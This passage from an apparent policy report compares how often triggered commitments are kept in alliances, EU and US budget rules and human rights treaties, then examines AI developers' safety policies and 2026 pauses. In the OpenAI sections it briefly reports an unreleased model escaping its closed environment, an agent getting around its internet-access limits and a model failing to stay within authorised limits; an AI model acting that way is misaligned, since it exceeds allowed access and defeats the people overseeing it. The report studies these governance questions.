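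The Cairo agreement is the best evidence for the critics. Iran signed it twelve days after the European notification, while it still faced the threat of renewed sanctions. Once the sanctions had returned, Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said the agreement no longer applied, and Iran formally ended it in November 2025 after the agency's board demanded more information.

But most of the damage came earlier. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Council that the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June 2025, for safety reasons after the attacks began (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). Iran suspended cooperation in early July, almost two months before the notification, and had dropped the deal's extra inspection rules years before that.

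Iran mostly blames the bombing for the halt in inspections. In November 2026 it told the agency that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened further attacks (JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*). Reza Najafi, its ambassador in Vienna, asked whether inspectors' information might help plan new strikes (Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*). Iranian officials have a reason to stress the attacks, since they deny that the sanctions returned at all. But their fear is understandable, and it would have existed without snapback. Najafi also said Iran had not suspended its basic obligations to the agency, and Iran has not followed North Korea out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

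The Europeans did lose leverage. Snapback could work as a threat only until they used it, and Iran had begun to bargain under it. The Europeans had little choice about the timing, because the threat would have expired three weeks later. The six-month extension might have been worth accepting if it had kept their right to notify again. They would have lost little on those terms, because inspectors gained almost nothing in the year that followed. But Iran would have had six more months without a firm duty to reveal its uranium, and a war had begun by the spring.

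## How often triggered obligations are honoured

Estimates of how often triggered obligations are honoured range from about 75% to almost zero, and much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. The estimates cover well over a hundred alliance promises and more than two thousand yearly budget results. Some cases can be classified either way. For example, UN sanctions on Iran returned as Resolution 2231 provided, but Russia and China then refused to apply them, so a researcher could defend recording the promise as kept or broken.

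### Alliances: from 75% to 14%

Leeds studied 143 cases between 1816 and 1944 in which a war triggered an alliance promise, and found that states kept about 75% of them. Early counts that ignored each treaty's conditions had put the rate at only 27% and 23%. Each case is one alliance's promise in one war, so a war that activates three treaties adds three cases. Under the usual coding rule, as Storm describes it, a state keeps a promise of help only if it fights on its partner's side, and a promise of neutrality if it stays out. Fighting against the partner breaks either promise.

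Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) and found that states kept 50% of their promises. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. Storm reports their results for defence pacts as percentages, from which the number of cases can be calculated.

| Period | All promises, Leeds | All promises, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | Defence pacts only, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann |
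|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | About 75% | 66% | 61% (36 of 59) |
| 1945–2003 | Not covered | 22% | 14% (6 of 43) |
| Whole period | Not covered | 50% | 41% (42 of 102) |

Most of the gap between 75% and 50% comes from the added years. The rest comes from revised data, since the two studies differ by about nine percentage points even for the years they share. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having fought only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. Storm could not establish what threshold the earlier work used. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also found that states kept 74% of promises to join an attack but only 41% of promises to defend a partner.

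The rate at which defence pacts were honoured after 1945 is very low, and Storm thinks this is partly because of how the cases were coded. All five American cases count as broken promises. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island near its coast that Taiwan's government held. The American treaty with Taiwan named Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands but left other territory to later agreement, so it was unclear whether the treaty covered Quemoy. The United States sent warships to escort supply convoys, and the island held out, but the case still counts as a broken promise because the Americans did not enter the fighting. The Football War, which involved commitments to both sides, adds two more broken promises.

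These objections are fair, but the rate is still low without the five American cases, with states keeping 6 of the remaining 38 promises, or 16%. Storm also notes that alliances tested after 1945 were more often tested repeatedly, so a few unreliable alliances can strongly affect the total.

Selection could matter more. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are solid and would be honoured 90% of the time, while the other 20 are shaky and would be honoured 20% of the time. The true average is 76%. If aggressors attack members of 5% of the solid alliances and 50% of the shaky ones, researchers will observe four tests of solid alliances and ten of shaky ones, and find that states honoured about 40%. Nobody knows the real proportions. The example shows only that a low observed rate is compatible with mostly reliable alliances, which is a good reason not to use 14% as a forecast for NATO.

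### EU budget limits

The European Fiscal Board's secretariat scores every EU member state each year against four budget rules. *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020) describes a version of the database that covers 28 countries from 1998 to 2019, or 616 scores for each rule. A country passes or fails on the figures alone, even when the law allows an exception.

A country passes the deficit rule if its deficit is at or below 3% of GDP, or exceeds that by no more than 0.5% of GDP for a single year. The debt rule requires debt below 60% of GDP, or an excess over 60% that has shrunk by a twentieth a year on average over three years. A country passes the structural balance rule if it has reached its medium-term objective or improved its structural balance by at least 0.5% of GDP that year. The expenditure rule limits spending growth to the economy's estimated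 long-run growth, less a margin for countries that still have to adjust.

| Rule | 1998–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 67% | 33% | 77% | 64% |
| Debt | 80% | 59% | 61% | 69% |
| Structural balance | 43% | 34% | 56% | 46% |
| Expenditure | 31% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| All four | 55% | 42% | 61% | 55% |

The overall 55% includes many hypothetical scores, because the database applies the rules to years before they existed and to countries before they joined. The expenditure rule became law only in 2011. Its pass rate was higher afterwards, but so was the structural balance rule's, and Europe was recovering from a deep recession.

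Economic growth makes the two best-known rules, on deficits and debt, easier to meet, because tax receipts rise and the deficit shrinks without any decision by the government. In 2007 more than 80% of member states met both, although far fewer met the structural balance rule. The financial crisis then cut the share meeting the deficit rule to a third.

These scores mostly measure whether a trigger fired, not whether the government then corrected its budget. Evidence on the correction is somewhat more encouraging. Between 1998 and 2021, after allowing for economic conditions, a country's structural balance relative to the rule was on average about 0.5% of GDP better in years under the excessive deficit procedure than in its other years. For the expenditure rule, the difference was about 1% of GDP. Governments in the procedure seem to have tried to correct their budgets, even if many missed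 their deadlines.

Governments also learned how large a shortfall the EU would tolerate. Since 2011 the Commission has treated a shortfall of up to 0.5% of GDP on the structural balance and expenditure rules as broad compliance. Larch and Santacroce found that the average shortfall among countries that missed the requirements then converged on 0.5%, which they call a "magnet" effect. The new rules may produce the same behaviour. In a survey for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026), just over a quarter of national budget watchdogs thought their country was likely to keep fully within its 2026 spending limit, and many expected compliance to depend on using the permitted margins.

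### Large states and small ones

Luxembourg, Sweden, Denmark, Bulgaria, Finland, Ireland and Estonia passed at least two-thirds of the tests between 1998 and 2019. France, Italy, Greece and Portugal passed a third or fewer. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Greece and Portugal have about as many people as Sweden, though none of the best performers is large. Countries with average debt above 90% of GDP passed 42% of the tests, while those with debt below 60% passed 70%. Debt and compliance affect each other, because repeated deficits add to the debt and high interest payments make the next target harder to reach.

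The effect of a country's size is clearer in how the EU treats countries that miss their targets. LSE's *An uneven playing field* (2016) reports that large states and states with Eurosceptic voters tend to get the Commission's assessments of their budgets watered down. Britain, France and Germany all benefited from this. In the model from *Why do bigger countries have more problems with the Stability and Growth Pact?*, governments of larger countries prefer to cut deficits slowly because they are not worried about the risk of breaching the Pact and their economies fluctuate less. The ministers' refusal to act against France and Germany in 2003 fits both accounts.

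A compliance rate can also rise because the rule has changed. Under the definitions in the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, which now runs to 2025, a country with debt above 90% of GDP passes the debt rule from 2025 if its debt ratio falls by one percentage point in the year. Under the old test, a country with debt of 130% of GDP had to cut it by about 3.5 points. The same budget can therefore fail in 2024 and pass in 2025. The European Fiscal Board (2025) also found that a gap opened in budget supervision in 2024, while attention was on introducing the new framework, and that governments spent unexpected revenue instead of reducing their deficits.

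### Rules that work without being met

Countries also set their own budget rules. Reuter (2017), in *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, checked 51 of these rules in 20 EU states for each year from 1995 to 2015 and found that governments met them about half the time. As with the EU database, Reuter calculated compliance without regard to escape clauses, which 30% of the rules had, so some of the failures must have been lawful. He did account for the clauses when analysing the causes of compliance.

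An earlier study, *National numerical fiscal rules* (Reuter, 2015), looked at 23 such rules in 11 countries and found that a rule can affect what governments do even if they often miss it. A numerical limit gives ministers a target, and budgets tend to move towards it even when they do not reach it. A yes-or-no measure of compliance misses this effect. It would score a country that promised to halve its fishing catch but cut it by 40% the same as one that ignored the promise.

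Sanctions and automatic correction seem to help a little. In figures for 2000 to 2014 from Reuter's *Numerical Expenditure Rules* (2015), governments met spending rules backed by either mechanism in 67% of years, and rules with neither in 58%. But governments planned to comply in 94% of forecasts when they faced sanctions or automatic correction, and in 35% when they did not. These mechanisms may therefore have improved plans far more than results, since a forecast is easier to adjust than a budget.

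### Automatic cuts in the United States

Congress has several times enacted spending cuts that take effect unless it passes another law to stop them. This default resembles snapback, except that Congress can cancel its own promise.

The clearest count of how often a trigger was honoured comes from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. A 1997 law set a target for Medicare's spending on doctors, linked to economic growth, and required lower fees if spending exceeded it. The formula called for a cut in each of the 14 years from 2002 to 2015. Fees fell by about 5% in 2002, but Congress overrode the cut in every later year, using 17 temporary laws before it abolished the formula in April 2015. Most of these laws postponed the cut without forgiving the overspending, so the cut due grew from about 4% for 2003 to about 27% for 2012, which made each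 further postponement harder to refuse.

Congress honoured the formula for doctors' fees only once in 14 years, but the formula still helped restrain spending. Between 2003 and 2014 Congress never raised the fees by much more than 2% in a year, and in several years it froze them. It also usually found savings elsewhere to pay for postponing the cuts. Doctors had to lobby every year to avoid a cut, which left them poorly placed to ask for an increase.

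A 1985 US law set deficit targets for the federal budget, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, the president had to order across-the-board cuts, known as a sequester. This rule triggered cuts for four budget years. The 1986 cuts, which the law capped at $11.7 billion, took effect. Congress replaced the 1988 and 1991 cuts with negotiated budget deals and kept only part of the 1990 cuts. In 1987 it also postponed the zero-deficit target from 1991 to 1993.

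The actual deficit exceeded the target in every year from 1986 to 1990. In 1989 it was about $17 billion over, but no sequester followed because the trigger relied on a forecast made at the start of the budget year, which was just low enough to avoid one. The president's budget office made that forecast. The law had originally given the decisive role to the head of Congress's audit agency, but the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 1986.

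In 2011 Congress tried again, giving a committee of its members a few months to agree on savings of at least $1.2 trillion over ten years, with automatic cuts to follow if they failed. Congress meant the cuts to be intolerable to both parties. The committee failed, Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced them, and on 1 March 2013 about $85 billion of cuts took effect. Within two months Congress had passed a law to end the unpaid leave of air traffic controllers, which was delaying flights. It then raised the spending limits for every budget year from 2014 to 2021, in four deals.

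The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 requires cuts if new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, but it had produced none by the end of 2025. Congress leaves expensive laws out of the balance, postpones the balance or resets it to zero, as it did after the tax cuts of 2017. The tax and spending law of July 2025, expected to add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, would have required cuts of about $45 billion to Medicare in 2026, but the law that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 reset the balance to zero.

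The 2013 cuts took effect and nearly all the Medicare cuts did not, but all had the same default, so the default alone cannot explain the difference. Both parties wanted to spare doctors and could agree on a law to do it. Both also disliked the 2013 sequester, but Republicans wanted to replace it with other spending cuts, while Democrats wanted to replace it partly with higher taxes. A reversed default gives little protection against a consensus to escape, but it holds when its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. In the Security Council in 2025, the supporters of sanctions relief were also too few.

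### Emergencies and human rights

The escape clauses in human rights treaties come with their own obligation. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government that suspends rights in an emergency must immediately tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why.

In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), the study of emergencies that Helfer reviews, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss compared such notices with declared states of emergency under the Covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. They found that stable democracies used the clauses most. They argue that a notice gives leaders time by showing voters and judges at home that the suspension is lawful and temporary, and that this matters little to leaders whom neither can remove. The study records who used the clauses and how, but it does not give a rate of compliance, because a government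 that files a notice may still suspend more than the emergency requires.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 100 countries declared some form of emergency. Only a little over 20 of the 173 parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gave notice that they were suspending rights, as did ten of the 47 parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. In April 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee urged governments that had suspended rights without notice to send it immediately.

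The lack of notices from other governments is hard to interpret. Both treaties allow ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly to protect public health, so a government with a proportionate lockdown may have had nothing to notify. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain all took that view. The ten states that did notify under the European Convention, including Latvia, Estonia, Georgia, Armenia and San Marino, were all small or medium-sized. They may have been more cautious, or more worried about losing in court. The low number of notices therefore cannot show how many governments broke the rules.

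### The results by outcome

The table sorts the counts by the six possible outcomes of a trigger. "Not separated" means that the researchers either combined that outcome with others or left it out.

| Obligation | Honoured | Excused | Rewritten | Blocked | Exited | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance promises, 1816–1944 (Leeds) | About 75% | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | About 25% |
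| Alliance promises, 1945–2003 (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann) | 22% | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 78% |
| EU budget limits, 1998–2019 | 55% within the limits | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | None | Not separated |
| National budget rules, 1995–2015 | About 50% | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| Medicare fee cuts, 2002–2015 | 1 of 14 | None | 13 of 14 | None | Not possible | None |
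| Cuts under the 1985 US deficit law | 1 of 4 | None | 3 of 4 | None | Not possible | None |
| Yearly spending limits under the 2011 US law, 2013–2021 | 1 of 9, after a reduction | None | 8 of 9 | None | Not possible | None |
| US pay-as-you-go cuts, 2010–2025 | None | None | All that fell due | None | Not possible | None |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights during COVID-19 | Not counted | More than 20 states gave notice | None | None | None | Unknown |

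The large international datasets provide little information for the middle columns. The EU database counts a government that overshot in 2020 under the general escape clause as non-compliant, just like one with no excuse. Alliance researchers leave out promises that had lapsed or been renounced before the war, so an ally that saw the war coming and left in time is not counted as a failure. The American rows are more precise because a legislature has to act in public to cancel its own cut. They contain no breaches because Congress can always make its failure lawful.

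### Why no single rate will do

The alliance and EU counts are not directly comparable, because an alliance case exists only if somebody starts a war, while the EU database includes every year in which a government stayed under the limit without trying. A fair comparison would count only the EU governments that had to correct an excess, but the published pass rates are not limited to them.

Pooling the datasets would also make the result depend mostly on the largest one. The EU database has 2,464 scores, 55% of them passes. Adding the 102 defence pact cases and the 14 Medicare cuts gives a combined rate of 54%, while averaging the three rates equally gives 34%. Neither figure is the rate for any actual type of promise, and a drafter could justify either one, depending on whether they wanted a high or a low number. The burden of honouring a promise varies just as widely, from a slightly smaller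 budget to a war.

A high compliance rate also does not show that a promise was demanding, as the orchestra example illustrates. The low rate of treaty exit, fewer than one per hundred ratifications, does not show that treaties are demanding either. A more useful question is whether the same features are associated with compliance in datasets that otherwise have little in common.

### What goes with compliance in more than one dataset

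Independent domestic scrutiny has the broadest evidence behind it. EU countries that had an independent budget watchdog before 2011 passed 20 percentage points more of the EU tests than those that set one up later. Reuter found that national rules were more likely to succeed with independent monitors, especially if there were warnings during the year. Governments were also more careful with emergency powers where courts and voters were strong. These are all correlations, and countries that value discipline are also likely to create a watchdog. Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues (2023), in *Do National Fiscal Rules Support Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules?*, found that merely having a national budget rule made no difference to compliance with the EU's rules, but having a well-designed rule and keeping it did. That result probably partly reflects disciplined governments complying with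 both sets of rules.

The evidence that democracies are more reliable is mixed. Leeds found non-democracies more likely to break alliances. Gartzke and Gleditsch, whose work Long summarises in *A Winning Proposition?*, found the opposite and argued that shifting majorities and interest groups make democracies unreliable. IGCC's *Why democracies aren't more reliable alliance partners* attributes reliability to the strategic situation and opportunities to renege rather than to domestic institutions. In these studies, having a specific body check a specific promise is more consistently linked to compliance than the type of government is.

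Powerful states comply less in both the alliance and the EU data, probably in both cases because punishing them would hurt other states too. Weak states such as Portugal and Greece can also have poor records. Hardship predicts noncompliance less consistently than one would expect. EU governments broke the deficit limit far more often in recessions, but Reuter found no clear effect of the business cycle on compliance with national rules, perhaps because some of those rules already adjust for it.

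Promises tend to be kept more often when they are recent and the people who made them are still in office. Reuter found that governments kept rules set out in coalition agreements significantly more often than rules in statutes or constitutions, even though coalition agreements have less legal force. The ministers who negotiate a coalition agreement are usually the ones who carry it out, within a few years. States honoured pacts to attack together, which they often sign with a particular war in mind, much more often than defence pacts, which may wait decades for a test. Leeds's evidence on changes since signing is consistent with this pattern. The American cuts also fit, since each new Congress inherited a formula that it had not written and could repeal.

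No study in this group was designed to test whether a promise's age affects compliance across all these fields. People may make short-term promises only when they already intend to act, in which case shortening a commitment would raise the compliance rate without changing what anybody does. Leeds's result is harder to explain that way, because it compares promises that states had already chosen to make and finds that they failed more often when circumstances had since changed. That is some reason to have parties reaffirm a long-term trigger at regular intervals, while the people who will have to honour it are in office.

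## AI safety commitments that have already been tested

Most of the people who wrote the big AI companies' safety pledges still run those companies. That should help the pledges last if promises hold up better while their makers are in office. But the same people can change the pledges when they like. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

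In these if-then commitments, an AI developer or a state promises to take a stated safety measure if AI systems reach a stated capability. The trigger is a finding, usually based on tests, that a model can do something dangerous. For example, if a model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, the developer would have to make the model much harder to steal and misuse. Holden Karnofsky argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about how soon such systems will arrive can still agree now on how to respond. Countries sharing a fishery can likewise agree on a danger level while disagreeing about how soon stocks will reach it.

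### From company policies to Seoul

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic grouped safety measures into levels and promised to have each level in place before its models needed it. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

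At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, as long as they explained publicly how.

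One of the Seoul promises was that companies would publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had counted only twelve companies with published policies by the end of that year (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). All twelve were among the twenty signatories, including those that joined later, so 60% of the signatories had kept the promise, some of them late. METR may not have counted every document that a company would call a framework. Still, publishing a document is one of the easiest obligations in this field to meet, so it is not encouraging that eight signatories were missing from METR's count.

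### What happens if a rival is careless

All three companies have a competitor exception, a term that lets a party relax its obligation when a rival has no similar obligation or doesn't keep it. The exceptions work quite differently.

OpenAI's April 2025 version makes safeguards a standing duty, but lets the company lower them if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

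Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whether the company has a duty to delay at all depends on what its rivals do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is the loosest of these commitments. It treated some measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them could depend on whether others adopted something similar.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
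|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is careless | May lower its safeguards, on the conditions above | No duty to delay | May choose not to adopt the measure |
| Nobody knows what rivals are doing | The safeguards stay | No duty to delay | Not specified |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal Google councils |
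| Who can change the text | Company leaders, by the same process | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with other developers to justify going ahead, the Trust and the board must both approve, which is a real but internal check.

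Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In Anthropic's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold improvement would bring an 81-fold one.

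If Anthropic builds such a model and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. A four-month lead would therefore require a delay of at most about four months. If rivals are close and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them take strong precautions, it must match those precautions and delay until it can. Neither duty applies if any close rival is careless, or if Anthropic lacks the information to tell, which it expects to happen often.

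Under the Iran resolution, sanctions returned if the Security Council could not agree, whereas Anthropic's commitment lets the company go ahead under uncertainty. It also has no duty to hold back when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic would still have to explain publicly the risks, how it compares with its rivals and why the benefits justify continuing. This requirement resembles the proof of hardship that Pelc thinks limits abuse of trade safeguards, except that no judge reviews it.

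None of the three companies needs outside consent to amend its policy. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, whereas a state leaving a treaty usually has to wait six or twelve months. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. They can change a framework if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days, so the law does little to stop a company from rewriting its commitments. Anthropic also handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so the law applies less directly to its main policy.

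### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was unilateral. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to act promptly to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. The company would withdraw the model as a last resort, and it would pause the training of comparable models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, describe the old policy as a commitment to keep risk acceptable, including by pausing development.

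Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier policy on 24 February. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses while others continue loses its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that setting controls for future models in advance had been too rigid. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry.

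The change came as one of the old triggers was getting close. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for AI research, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, doing much of what the trigger would have required without conceding that it had fired.

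Anthropic has since revised the replacement threshold twice. In April it specified that the overall pace of AI progress must double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that the test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI tools contribute. If a chip shortage would have cut progress to a third of its usual pace and AI tools restored it to normal, the tools would have tripled the speed of research without meeting the test. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which is a sensible aim, but the trigger now fires later than some readers of the February text would have expected.

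Anthropic had adjusted its rules near a deadline before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days past its three-month limit, disclosed this, and extended the limit to six months. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it applied that level to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. The company gave plausible reasons each time, and some of its later changes tightened the rules. In April 2026, for instance, it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

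*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the rewrite, predicts that some readers will be upset at the move away from hard commitments. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals did not hold back. It also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

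This defence is accurate about the wording, but the policy has changed a good deal. Under the versions in force from late 2024, Anthropic could invoke the escape clause only if it concluded that a particular rival was creating a serious risk, acknowledged the danger publicly and pressed the American government to regulate. Now it needs no escape clause, because the duty to delay never arises if a rival is careless. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to develop a model whose risks stay above the threshold. Anthropic can answer that the Seoul text lets approaches evolve and that it has explained the change, which is probably enough to avoid breaching the letter of the pledge.

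Whether the rewrite was wise depends on how much one company's restraint influences the others. If a pause by one developer changes nothing elsewhere, Anthropic is right that it would mostly hand the lead to someone less careful. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that rivals adopt good practices once job candidates start citing them, and he calls the effect very strong. No company had tried a pledge to pause for long enough to show whether it would spread in the same way. It might have, or it might have been too expensive, since stopping work for months costs far more than copying a testing method.

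The new policy includes a public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic describes as targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met one of these goals almost three months early. It had developed an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that works at least as well as the outside researchers it pays to look for them. Downs and colleagues would have predicted that a company would keep a modest promise like this one.

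### OpenAI stops training twice

In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its closed environment. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

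OpenAI came at least close to a written trigger. In its 2025 framework, it had promised that if a model reached the highest risk level, Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out this level for the hacking abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. OpenAI appears to have kept its promise, but it alone decided that the safeguards were adequate, less than four weeks after raising the alarm. The escape from the closed environment was not a trigger under the framework, which is based on capability levels. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the summer's events.

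The September pause went further. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after several incidents. In one of them, an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, had got around the limits on its internet access, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. No capability threshold required this response. In early December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. OpenAI had said only that it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the pause ends at its own judgement, as the EU's general escape clause once ended at the Commission's.

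OpenAI has since presented the pause as evidence of good faith. In a 30 November essay, which the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises, it said that stopping had hurt its competitive position and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. No independent estimate of that harm exists. The incidents also gave the company other reasons to stop, including the need to find out what had gone wrong.

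In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a Reuters report that cites the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A written rule probably required this decision. Under the 2025 framework, a model at either of the two risk levels cannot go on general release until the safeguards are sufficient, including those against the model's own misbehaviour. If OpenAI rated the new model's risk as high as its predecessor's, a release would have been hard to defend. Shelving the model also cost less than a training pause would have, because the company could go on selling the earlier model.

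### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He wanted better security and closer agreement between the model's behaviour and human values before training began, and said he would extend the delay if the work was not far enough along by January. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay.

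Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It delayed the full internal use of one model to test and monitor it further (UA.News, *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than a hundred other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

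In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nine months later it paused even though its policy did not require it to. The policy's duties to delay did not apply because Anthropic had not announced that a model had crossed its automation threshold. Since April the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in other circumstances.

The delay can also be read less favorably. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days earlier, and Amodei was asking Congress to regulate the industry in the same essay, so a voluntary delay was good publicity. Six weeks is also a short delay. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence while setting its example. But investors in a newly listed company dislike delays,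 and nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking a rule if it had started on time.

### The EU moves the date

Governments have been at least as ready as companies to move their triggers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select staff or banks use to judge borrowers. Makers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The trigger for most of these duties was a date, 2 August 2026.

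By 2025 the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that firms were to follow. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and Parliament and the Council agreed. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), six days before the duties would have applied. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

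If lawmakers had not agreed on a delay in time, the duties would have applied by default. That default gave no more protection than it had given the Medicare formula, because hardly anyone with a vote wanted the duties to start without standards. That was a good reason for delay, but the EU had set the original date itself, and firms that prepared on time gained little over those that waited. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the three companies above, had applied since 2025 and stayed in place.

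### A convention with wide exclusions

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention comes into force once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

Article 16 is its nearest equivalent to a trigger. If a state considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed. The state itself decides whether this condition is met, and it only has to make the assessment, not impose a moratorium or ban.

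The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the trouble at OpenAI in 2026 came from models in training or under test. A state that wanted to apply the convention could argue that a test in which an agent enters other people's computers meets this condition. Each state may choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or take other suitable measures.

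A state can leave at any time, and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. That wait is shorter than most treaties require. But the treaty imposes so few firm duties that states have little reason to leave, and a government under pressure would more likely rely on an exclusion.

### The White House accord

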